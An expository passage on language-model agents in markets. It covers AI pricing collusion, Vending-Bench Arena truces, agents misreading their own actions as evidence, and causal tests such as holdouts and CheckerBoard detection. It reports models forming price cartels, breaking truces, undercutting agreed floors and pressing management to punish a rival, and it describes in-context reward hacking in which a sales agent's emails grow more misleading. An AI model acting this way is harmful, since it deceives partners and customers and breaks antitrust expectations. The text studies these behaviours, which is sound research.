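Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that some differences between sellers lower prices substantially. They start from a simple model in which both sellers keep a high price until one of them cuts, and then both charge the Nash price forever. This matches the example at the start of this section when the rival responds after one period, so both sellers in that example need a δ of at least 0.5 to keep the high price. If only one of them is that patient, the other will cut its price, and both will then charge the Nash price.

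If a seller cannot reliably see its rival's price, it may not notice a price cut, so the rival is less likely to face retaliation for making one.

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions with agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. They made agents patient or short-sighted by changing the time horizon in their instructions, and gave some agents less data on rivals' past prices.

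| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning seller that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
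| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |

The fall from 22% to 10% fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the mixed pair tried to keep prices high and failed. If a patient agent always charged 22% above the competitive level and a short-sighted agent always charged the competitive price, the average would be 11% without either responding to the other. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, would test more directly whether the other responds. The agents' written reasoning offers some support for the theory, because the patient agent had less reason to cooperate with a rival that could not credibly threaten to punish price cuts later.

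The result for data is harder to explain as an average, because both agents in that pair had the same aim. Seeing less of the rival's past was enough to lower the price from 22% to 7% above the competitive level.

When a language model competed with a Q-learning seller, their prices did not settle at a stable high level within 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning seller could not interpret the cooperative signals in the language model's prices. They think this may explain why margins at the petrol stations rose only when every local competitor had adopted software.

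Sellers can coordinate on high prices even when they use different models. When Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices took longer to settle but ended almost as high as with identical models. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed high when the sellers used different agents. Coordination seems to depend on whether each seller can recognise and respond to the other's price changes.

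An agent that learns how rivals respond in one market therefore cannot assume that rivals in another will respond the same way. A price cut that would start a price war in one market can be profitable in another that has a fourth seller or a rival with a shorter planning horizon.

### Truces and undercutting in Vending-Bench Arena

The agents in these experiments could communicate only through prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, also lets agents send email in its *Vending-Bench* simulations. A language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, buying stock, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. Each model runs its business alone in one version, while in the other, called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers.

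In July 2026, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in the Arena. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

The undercut cost Sol one cent of its 65-cent margin on each bottle. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Dmytro Sizov, 2026) reports that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day, Opus lowered its price to $2.14 and sent Sol an angry email accusing it of manipulation. Opus said it would not report Sol to the simulation's management, since what Sol had done was competitive and not fraudulent. Sol then complained to the management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified, but the management never intervened.

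The collapse in water sales was an outside shift for Opus, because Sol would have cut its price whatever Opus did after agreeing. Sol then lost its one-cent advantage because Opus matched the cut, so Sol had caused that shift itself, though it complained as if Opus had committed an offence. Sol had clearly predicted that the others would accept a price floor and that it could profit by undercutting it, but it is less clear whether Sol had predicted how quickly Opus would match its price.

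Such truces rarely held. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus recognised that fixing prices might violate US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and agreements to divide up the products. The counts don't show which model was the least reliable partner, because they don't include how many truces each one made.

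Press reports have sometimes confused the results of the two versions. Opus 5 made more money than Sol when each ran a business alone, but Sol came slightly ahead in the Arena. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, gives these Arena balances in its summary of an article whose headline says that Opus colluded with its rivals to win. The balances for running alone come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, and those for the September round, which had three newer models, come from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

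| Model | Arena round | Average balance alone | Arena balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | July | – | about $3,200 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 |

Every model with both figures made less in the Arena, as expected when several machines share a location. The difference does not measure the effect of rivals' responses, because a model would also lose customers to rivals that never changed their prices. Results from one Arena round are also a poor guide to another, because the opponents were different.

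The models' tendency to collude also changed from one version to the next. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but did so less than its predecessors. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable formed cartels in nine of twelve runs. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5, which replaced it in the September round, considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it each time and never took part.

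These are a few games in an invented market, so they can show that language models sometimes make truces, break them and match an undercut within days, but not how often agents in real shops would do so. The differences between versions are still a warning for any agent that learns its rivals' habits from experience. If an agent had learned how a competitor running Opus 5 responds to a proposed price floor, it would be wrong about that competitor once the competitor's owner upgraded to Opus 5.5, even though the agent had done nothing to cause the change.

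## When an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence

A seller can learn something from a rival's price cut, perhaps that the rival has too much stock. It learns nothing like this from its own price cut, because it already knew its reasons for making it. A model trained on people's actions can mistake its own action for evidence of whatever usually led those people to act that way.

### Two boxes

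*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows the error in a small example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

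Now the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks at random, and suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice as an observation, like one of the expert's choices, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | chose box 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

because the expert always chooses box 1 when the prize is there and never otherwise. The model becomes certain that it will find the prize. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2.

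The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which the "do" below indicates. The model was equally likely to pick box 1 wherever the prize was, so

P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

Opening the box then reveals the answer. An agent can learn from the effects of its action, but not from having taken it.

When rewards are noisy, seeing the results may not correct the error. In a second example, one of five options pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates the expert starts by giving each option a 1 in 5 chance of being the best. Suppose it tries option 3 and gets nothing. The chance that option 3 is the best should fall to 1 in 13. But if the model counts its own choice as evidence, the choice multiplies the odds that option 3 is the best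 by six, while the failure only divides them by three. The chance therefore rises to 1 in 3, and the model is more confident in option 3 after seeing it fail.

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, with 20 rounds per run. The version that treated its choices as evidence settled on a wrong option in two of the three runs. In one of these, it chose option 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and collected five rewards. The version that treated its choices as interventions explored more and was mostly choosing the best option by the end of every run.

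### When the error arises

The error can occur only if a hidden cause, one the agent cannot see, influenced the recorded actions and also affects the outcome. Both calculations give the same answer if the agent can see where the prize is, or if the people in the records chose at random. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when an agent's observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

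The order of events matters too. If somebody put the prize in whichever box the agent chose, choosing box 1 really would guarantee that the prize was there. The agent therefore needs to know what causes what, and the records alone may not show it.

Suppose a human ad buyer doubled the bids on the one day in five when a shop held a sale. On those days 6% of clicks led to a purchase, compared with 2% on other days, and the bids did not affect these rates. The records include the bids and purchases but not the sales. An agent that learns from these records and doubles its bid on random days will expect 6% of clicks to lead to a purchase, but on average only 2.8% will. It could easily conclude that demand has collapsed, although customers are behaving as before.

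More records of the same kind would not help. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the agent act during training, asking an expert who knows the hidden cause what the right action would have been, and training the agent on the answer. This resembles DAgger, which corrects compounding errors in imitation learning, but this method works only if the expert knows the hidden cause. An agent trained only on old recordings has no expert to ask, and the paper left that case as an open problem.

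### How animals subtract their own movements

Animals similarly have to distinguish the effects of their own movements from everything else they sense. When a fly turns left, its surroundings sweep to the right across its eyes, as they would if the surroundings themselves had moved. A fly turns to follow its surroundings when they move, but when it turns by choice, it doesn't react to the motion this causes.

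In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed an explanation they called the reafference principle. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes the idea and the experiment behind it. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called the efference copy, to the part that handles sensation. That part uses the copy to predict what the movement will feel or look like, subtracts the prediction from the incoming sensation, and treats whatever remains as coming from outside.

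Von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the direction in which its surroundings seemed to move. Once the fly started turning, it kept going in circles. If the brain simply switched off the reflex to follow moving surroundings whenever the fly moved voluntarily, the fly would not have kept circling. Suppose a normal turn produces visual motion of +1 and the brain subtracts a predicted +1, leaving 0. With the head rotated, the motion is −1, so the subtraction leaves −2. The fly mistakes this remainder for movement of its surroundings and turns further to follow it.

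Some animals learn from experience to predict the signals they cause. African mormyrid fish detect prey by its weak electric field, but they also produce electric pulses, and their receptors respond to each pulse for about 100 milliseconds. Ignoring all signals for that long would hide the prey. In one experiment, the neuroscientist Curtis Bell used a drug to stop a fish's pulses but not the brain's commands to produce them, and delivered an artificial pulse with each command. Over several minutes, the brain cells' response to the pulse faded. When Bell stopped the artificial pulses, the command alone produced an inverted version of the original response, which was what the fish had learned to subtract. That response also faded as the fish unlearned it.

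To do the same, an artificial agent would need a record of its actions, a model of their effects, and a comparison of the predicted effects with what happened. The bidder that doubled its bids, for example, saw the cost of a click rise from $1.00 to $1.40. If its model predicts that the higher bids will add 30 cents, it should attribute the other 10 cents to outside causes. But if the bids added all 40 cents, the agent will wrongly attribute 10 cents of its own effect to the market, a mistake much like that of the fly with the rotated head.

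*From Detecting Agency to Doing Work* (2026) builds such a comparison into a simple simulated agent. The size of each learning step is proportional to

Own × Agency × Salience

where the three factors, each between 0 and 1, measure whether the experience belongs to the agent, whether the predicted effect of its action matches the outcome, and whether the outcome matters. If any factor is zero, the agent learns nothing from the event. This protects it from learning from accidents, but it has a cost. An agent that badly misjudges its own effect will get a low score for agency, and so learn little from the mistake.

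### Why markets are harder than muscles

An electric fish senses its own pulse almost at once, and the next pulse has much the same effect. Markets can take far longer to respond. Where two competing German petrol stations both adopted pricing software, margins began to rise only about a year later. An agent that sees an effect after a year will have taken thousands of other actions by then, and can't easily tell which actions caused it.

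Rivals also respond strategically. A rival that matched the first price cut may ignore the second or undercut the third, whereas a fish doesn't change its pulse by learning to predict it. By acting on its model of its own effects, the agent can therefore make that model out of date.

An agent can predict correctly every time and still be wrong about the cause. A brain that learns the way the fish's does would also learn to subtract an outside signal that happened to arrive with every command. A seller makes the same mistake when its price changes coincide with its rivals' and it attributes the combined effect to its own. The test described earlier set prices by coin toss to avoid this.

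### Language models that read their own words

As a language model writes, its own words become part of its input. The people who wrote its training text often knew things that the text doesn't state, so their words are evidence about those things, but the model's own words are not. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction that the menu has tacos instead, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. They argue that a model should treat its own words as interventions and the user's words as observations, whereas an ordinary text predictor treats both alike.

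*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarise sections of a book and then summarise the summaries. Each new model trained on summaries written by a different model, so its own summaries were unlike the ones it had learned from. The researchers identified this as the auto-induced shift that Krueger and colleagues had described. They did not measure how much harm it did, but they trained the model on the lowest level of summaries first because of it.

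In the running-sum experiments described earlier, Sinha and colleagues found that planted errors reduced the accuracy of even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after a correct history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model drifts towards "a personality that makes errors". This would be another form of the two-box mistake, with the model mistaking its own errors for evidence of a hidden cause, the writer's carelessness.

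The models that reasoned before answering may have avoided the effect because their reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason, while telling them to check their answers only partly removed the effect.

But reasoning does not always protect a model. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems with incorrect solutions and told them to check each solution first. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. The results may differ from Sinha and colleagues' because these models saw a full line of reasoning they could partly copy, rather than just a wrong number. In an arithmetic puzzle,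 their new answers were indeed similar in structure to the wrong ones.

Most of those wrong solutions came from other models, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of errors in the input, regardless of which model made them. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous answer, and its accuracy gradually fell. Taking a majority vote among independent attempts improved the model's accuracy.

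Doing well on a problem at first also gives a model little protection against wrong answers in its earlier turns. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often GPT-4.1 solved each of a set of spatial puzzles with and without two such answers. The correlation between the two success rates was only 0.13, so how often it solved a puzzle without the errors poorly predicted how often it solved that puzzle after seeing them.

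The loop can also run through the outside world. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described in-context reward hacking, in which an agent gets better at its task over a series of steps while its behaviour becomes less safe. As *LCO* (2026) explains, the agent's outputs change its environment, and what it then observes shapes its next decision. For example, a sales agent might notice that a misleading subject line gets more replies and make the next one more misleading. This can happen without retraining the model. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models faulty tests as feedback and found considerable in-context reward hacking even in the latest ones.

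### Whether models recognise their own words

A model has to recognise its own words before it can treat them differently. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that models can do this to some extent. They had five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some written by the others. Every model was more certain about what came next when it was reading its own answer. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also missing from a model trained only to predict text, with no further training as an assistant.

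Becoming more certain after reading their own words does not show that the models discount those words as evidence, because a model that took its own words as confirmation would also become more certain.

When experimenters wrote the start of an answer for Llama-3.1-70B, the model could often tell that the words were not its own. Changing its record of what it had intended to write changed this judgement, which suggests that it compared the words with that record. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models usually denied intending a word that experimenters had inserted into their answer, but claimed to have intended it if the experimenters had also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier internal activity.

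Both studies resemble the reafference principle because a model compares an intention with a result. But the result was the model's own text, which appears immediately and exactly as written. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test agents that also read files and the output of software tools, and neither experiment involved changes in the world.

### Whether agents notice that something is wrong

An agent that compares what it expected with what happened should at least notice when an action has had no effect. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by freezing agents' tasks just after something unexpected happened and asking a model for the next action. In one case, an agent in a simulated company had to send new passwords to two colleagues. It tried to switch from its chat with Mike to its chat with Mark, but the click failed. Although the screen still showed Mike's chat,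 the agent assumed it had switched and sent Mark's password to Mike.

In cases of this type, models acted on something false 21% to 56% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, and two Llama models shared the highest. Another language model did the scoring, and its scores matched human scores in about three quarters of a sample. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are probably a poor guide to current agents.

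*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 50 office and software tasks, after removing, adding or falsifying information in the user's request, the procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Scores fell by an average of 22% on one set of tasks and 26% on the other. On the first set, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell only from 85.5 to 80.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell from 88 to 47.

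Xu and colleagues then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task that it had completed with the original information. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt, and in the last, it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user about it. The agent did not suspect in any run that its input had changed, and in 13 of the 30 it carried a false value into later steps.

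These runs were all failures by a model that was unusually sensitive to the changes, so they don't show how often agents in general notice problems. They exclude any runs in which an agent spotted the false information and recovered. An agent may also have doubts that it never writes down.

Changes that cause no error message seem especially hard to catch. For another model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5. When an agent causes a shift in a market, it usually gets no error message either.

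The experimenters made every change in AgentPerturb from outside, so it tests whether agents notice a change but not whether they can tell when they caused it. No published test seems to measure whether language-model agents can attribute changes in their environment to their own actions. Such a test could show an agent the same fall in sales in two simulated markets, one where its own emails had exhausted the customers and one where demand had dropped for an unrelated reason. The agent could then investigate before naming the cause.

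Developers can already trace some failures to a particular action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) returns an agent to an earlier step, has it choose again and runs the rest of the task many times to see how often the failure recurs. It takes the cause to be the last step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference. Shah contrasts this with asking a language model to find the responsible step by reading the log, which succeeds only about 14% of the time on a standard test. But replay works only if the developer can restore the environment, and Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. Once a sales agent has sent emails, the developer can't undo them to see how the market would have behaved without them.

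## Testing whether the agent caused the change

An agent can't replay a market, but it can compare places or periods in which it acted differently. Whether the comparison reveals the cause of a change depends on why the agent's actions differed. The argument has three steps:

1. A drift or novelty detector can show that the data have changed, but not why.
2. If the agent never varied its behaviour, or varied it only in step with outside conditions, its log fits both a self-caused and an outside explanation.
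3. To tell them apart, the agent therefore needs variation in its actions that is independent of outside conditions, or prior knowledge of how its actions affect the environment.

### What a detector can show

A drift detector compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to be chance. A novelty detector looks for individual inputs unlike those in the training data. Hodge and colleagues describe the aim as catching unfamiliar inputs and unsafe outputs before they cause harm. Doing so often doesn't require knowing the cause. For example, a self-driving car that meets thick fog should slow down whatever caused the fog.

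The cause matters more when the system has to decide whether to change its own behaviour. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses hospital models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. An ageing population changes the hospital's data whatever the model predicts. The model's predictions also change the data if staff follow up flagged patients and prevent some readmissions. A detector could raise an alarm in either case.

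Sometimes the environment is the same and only the measurement has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose inputs shift either because the population changes or because the software that prepares the data develops a fault. Similarly, if a sales agent's reply counter broke and missed some replies, the agent would record a lower reply rate even if people were replying as often as before.

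Using several measures together narrows the possibilities. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) found that different kinds of drift have typical patterns in the inputs, in the outcomes for given inputs and in a model's accuracy. No single measure was enough, though, and drifts with similar patterns could still need different responses.

Language-model agents often fail to follow up a surprise. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed one thing that an agent's successful strategy had relied on, but kept the task solvable. The agents often came across evidence of the change but did not work out its cause. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left complete solutions in the agents' working environments. In one benchmark, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37%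 to 50% of cases. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) found that current agents were limited both in exploring on their own initiative and in adapting when hidden rules changed.

### Logs that fit both explanations

A log can contain plenty of variation in an agent's actions and still not be enough to determine their effect. For example, a thermostat runs the heater harder on cold days to keep a room at 20°C. In the log, the heater's output rises and falls while the room temperature hardly changes, so the heater appears to have no effect. Its effect is actually large, but its output always changes with the weather, so the two effects cancel out.

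Control engineers call such records closed-loop data. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) describes a system with two properties that engineers could work out by testing it without its controller, but not from its ordinary operation. With the controller running, they would need both to know the controller's setting and to vary one of the inputs. The third step of the argument therefore understates what the agent needs in some cases, because it needs both independent variation and prior knowledge.

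An agent can also unintentionally stop varying its behaviour. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) considers a utility that always sets the price its current estimates recommend. Its prices may then vary too little to correct the estimates, which can settle on wrong values. OPEN, the method for predicting a robot's returns under a new policy, has a similar weakness if the robot has never walked.

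### Natural experiments and known delays

Accidental variation can be useful too. If a power cut stops the sales agent for a week, replies in that area can show what happens without its messages, provided the power cut didn't also affect customers. If the agent stopped because a surge of enquiries overloaded its server, the comparison would be misleading, because demand was unusual that week.

A cutoff can also help show whether the agent caused the change. Suppose the agent writes only to prospects who score at least 70. Those who score 69 and 70 are nearly alike, so a jump in purchases between the two scores is probably due to the messages. This comparison measures the effect on people near the cutoff. It misses any effect on the whole market, because that would reach people on both sides.

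Known delays can help rule out the agent as the cause of a change. If a rival's software updates prices only at midnight, it can't respond by noon to a price the agent changed at nine that morning. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) lists a delay of at least one time step among the usual conditions for working with closed-loop data, along with enough variation from outside the loop. But a change that comes after the expected delay may still be a coincidence. And if the agent announces its plans, rivals can respond before it acts.

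Prior knowledge can replace some experiments. A sales agent that has used 9,000 of its 10,000 names doesn't need a trial to learn that the list is running out. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) discusses an employer that hires workers who score above a threshold. Workers decide whether to train by comparing the expected gain in wages with the cost of training. If the employer knows how skilled and unskilled workers score, it only has to learn how training costs vary between workers. It can do so by trying several thresholds and seeing how many workers train each time. The employer still has to run some experiments, and what it learns from them depends on workers making decisions the way it assumes.

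### Leaving part of the market alone

The most direct source of independent variation is a holdout. Suppose the sales agent has 40 segments, such as dentists in a particular city, and leaves 20 randomly chosen segments alone for a month. At the start and end of the month, it sends a few test messages to people in every segment.

| Group | Reply rate at start | Reply rate at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
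| Contacted segments | 6% | 3% | −3 points |
| Holdout | 6% | 5% | −1 point |

The holdout fell by one point without the campaign, so outside shift caused that much of the drop. The contacted segments fell by two points more than the holdout, and that difference is self-caused.

Because the agent chose the segments at random, the two groups should have started out alike. The difference between 3% and 5% is therefore enough to estimate the self-caused part. The starting rates are needed to estimate the outside part, and they also provide a check on whether chance produced two very different groups. (Randomising the order of contact, as in the earlier list example, measures fatigue within a list but leaves no part of the market untouched.)

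With 1,000 test messages to each group at the end, the two-point difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points if every reply is independent. The standard error will be larger in practice, because dentists in the same city share news and local conditions. Sending more messages to the same 20 cities can't fully make up for having so few.

The estimate also fails if dentists in the holdout hear about the campaign. Suppose contacted dentists complain about it on a national forum, and their complaints alone lower the holdout's reply rate from 6% to 5%. Without the campaign, the rate would have stayed at 6% everywhere, so all three points of the fall in the contacted cities are self-caused. But the table is the same, so the agent still attributes one point to the market. If the complaints lowered the holdout's rate to 3% as well, the agent would conclude that its campaign had done nothing.

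Favourable word of mouth causes the opposite error. If the market rate would have fallen to 4% without the campaign, but recommendations from contacted dentists raise the holdout's rate to 5%, the agent attributes two points of the drop to its own actions when it caused only one.

The groups can affect each other even if their members never communicate. If the campaign damages the reputation of the agent's email domain, test messages from that domain may go to spam in both groups, and the agent will mistake the damage for outside shift. Holding out whole countries reduces contact between the groups but leaves fewer units to compare. Budget splitting can also keep two groups apart, but only an ad platform can arrange it.

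### Small random changes

A holdout is difficult when a system can't stop acting. An alternative is to run two slightly different versions at the same time. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe data that respond partly to the model and partly to outside events:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Here D(θ) is the distribution map, Pₜ is an outside distribution that changes over time, and αₜ is the outside distribution's share of the total. One of the paper's algorithms deploys two nearby models, which in practice could mean giving each to half of the population. The outside part is the same for both halves, so it cancels when the developer compares them.

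The developer's estimate of ε for the coin was 0.35 instead of 0.25 because the coin's own bias rose by 0.01 between the two deployments. If each model had predicted half the tosses in the second period, the measured biases would have been 0.11 and 0.135. Dividing their difference by the 0.1 gap between the models gives the correct 0.25.

Lee and Zrnic also show that outside shift weakens the feedback in retraining. If the model doesn't influence half of the data, the rest can respond twice as strongly before retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge. But they also show that the stable model changes whenever the outside data do, so retraining has to keep adjusting to it.

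A system that makes many predictions can vary every one of them. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, add a small random number to each prediction, record the number, and test whether it affects the next prediction for the same case. The number is independent of everything else, so it can affect the next prediction only through feedback, and the developer doesn't need to know how that feedback occurs.

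For linear feedback, the slope b is how much the next prediction changes for each unit added to the current one. Its standard error is about

s / (σ√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the natural variation in the next predictions, σ is that of the added noise, and n is the number of predictions. With noise a tenth as large as the natural variation, 100,000 predictions give a standard error of about 0.03, which is enough to detect a slope of 0.1. Subtracting the part of the next prediction that the current one already explains makes the estimate more precise.

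Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier in a search engine, using about 100,000 records. They added feedback themselves, using half a dozen rules that broke the method's assumptions, and the method still recovered the feedback's general shape. This is good evidence that the method tolerates a wrong model of the feedback, though it doesn't show that feedback occurred in a live system.

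### CheckerBoard detection

A model's predictions can also change which cases it receives. If creditworthy applicants tell their friends that a lender approved them, more people like them will apply. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tests for such effects with CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern.

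1. Divide the range of one feature, such as income, into bands, and predict "good risk" and "bad risk" in alternate bands. After a set number of cases, called a trial, swap the two predictions, and keep swapping after every trial.
2. Compare the first and last cases in each trial. For each predicted label, calculate how much the share of correct predictions changed during the trial, and how much the share of incorrect ones did.
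3. Put the changes for correct predictions in one group and those for incorrect predictions in another. A Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the values, checks whether one group tends to be higher. A p-value below the chosen level counts as a detection.

In the lending example, if the agent is causing the change, creditworthy applicants should become more common in the bands marked "good risk" during a trial. After a swap, the growth should move to the other bands, whereas an outside trend would be unlikely to follow the swaps.

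The main experiments used 100,000 simulated cases in each run, 50 repetitions, a significance level of 0.01 and, by default, trials of 1,000 cases. When there was no feedback, the method still detected feedback in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. A test at the 0.01 level should give a false alarm only about 1% of the time, though Gower-Winter and colleagues call the observed rate low. One possible reason for the extra false alarms is that the test assumes two independent groups, but the shares of correct and incorrect predictions add up to 1, so each determines the other.

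Short trials make detection harder because feedback has less time to build up. In a separate experiment where predictions made similar cases rarer, the method detected the weakest feedback in 4% of runs, less often than it raised a false alarm when there was no feedback (10%). It detected feedback ten times as strong in half of the runs, and the two strongest levels in at least 94%.

The method also needs to control a large share of the predictions. The next table shows the results when the deployed model, a simple threshold rule, made the remaining predictions.

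| Share of predictions made by the deployed model | Runs with feedback detected |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 58% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 99% | 2% |

The threshold rule caused its own feedback, which soon pushed the data into a stable state with little change left to detect. A model that guessed at random caused no feedback, and it could make up to about 75% of the predictions without detection falling much. Testing is therefore easiest before the data has stabilised under the model's influence.

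Two standard drift detectors did worse at identifying the cause. DDM, which tracks rising errors, missed the feedback every time, because feedback can make a model more accurate. ADWIN, which monitors the inputs, detected it more reliably than CheckerBoard when paired with the threshold rule, but it would have raised the same alarm for an outside shift.

CheckerBoard usually worked despite outside shifts, but it became much less reliable when sudden changes came more often than the swaps. It can also falsely detect feedback when a group of cases drifts from one band into another during a trial. An outside cycle that matched the swaps could cause the same error, which is a reason to swap at random times.

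Nearly all the evidence is synthetic. Gower-Winter and colleagues added artificial feedback to three real datasets. The method worked well on water quality and loans, except with the weakest feedback, but failed on credit card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. In *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025) still knew of no public dataset confirmed to contain this kind of shift. A live test would also mean giving some people predictions the developer expects to be wrong, which may be unacceptable when the predictions concern loans or drinking water.

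### Using past predictions as an input

A developer who can't experiment may still be able to estimate a model's effect from old records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) trains a second model to predict an outcome from a person's features and the original model's prediction about them. If the second model correctly separates the effect of the features from the effect of the prediction, the developer can enter a new model's predictions and estimate the outcomes without deploying the new model.

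Usually it can't separate them. Suppose a lender calculates a debt score x and predicts a loss of ŷ = 4x. Higher predicted losses lead to higher interest, which makes default more likely, so the actual loss is

y = 2x + 0.5ŷ

In the records, every loss equals 4x. This fits the true formula, but it also fits y = 4x, where predictions have no effect, and y = ŷ, where they determine the loss completely. If the lender switches to ŷ = 6x, the actual loss will be 5x, while the two false formulas give 4x and 6x. More records from the first model would not distinguish the formulas, because that model always gave the same prediction for the same score.

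Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three ways out:

- **Random predictions.** If two borrowers with a score of 1 got predictions of 3 and 5, their average losses would be 3.5 and 4.5. The difference gives the correct effect of 0.5 per unit. The records must include the kinds of predictions the new model would make.
- **Predictions more complex than the direct effect.** If the lender predicts 4x + x² and knows that debt itself affects losses in a straight line, any curve in the losses must come from the predictions.
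- **Predictions with jumps.** If the prediction changes from 0 to 4 at a score of 1, losses will jump by 2 there, while the effect of debt stays smooth. This resembles the cutoff in the sales example.

The second and third ways work without randomness, but they depend on assumptions about how the features and predictions affect outcomes. If predictions matter more for some borrowers than for others, a jump measures only the effect near the cutoff.

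Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated these effects using census data on income. When the first model's predictions were fixed and linear, including them as an input made the second model worse than leaving them out. When they added noise or more complex features, or rounded the predictions, the second model did about as well as one trained on data from the new deployment. With 200,000 records, a little noise was enough.

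These tests require the developer to log the predictions. Suppose the lender uses the two models at different times but records only debt scores and losses. The loss for borrowers with the same score is 4x under the first model and 5x under the second, so the lender may wrongly conclude that borrowers have become less reliable. For the same reason, an agent should log its actions and, if it chooses them at random, the probability of each one.

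The method assumes that predictions don't change which people apply, and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another's outcome. When people affect each other, changing one person's prediction doesn't have the same effect as deploying a new model for everybody. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using the method for small, gradual updates, since errors grow as the new model differs more from the old one.

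### Switching the whole market back and forth

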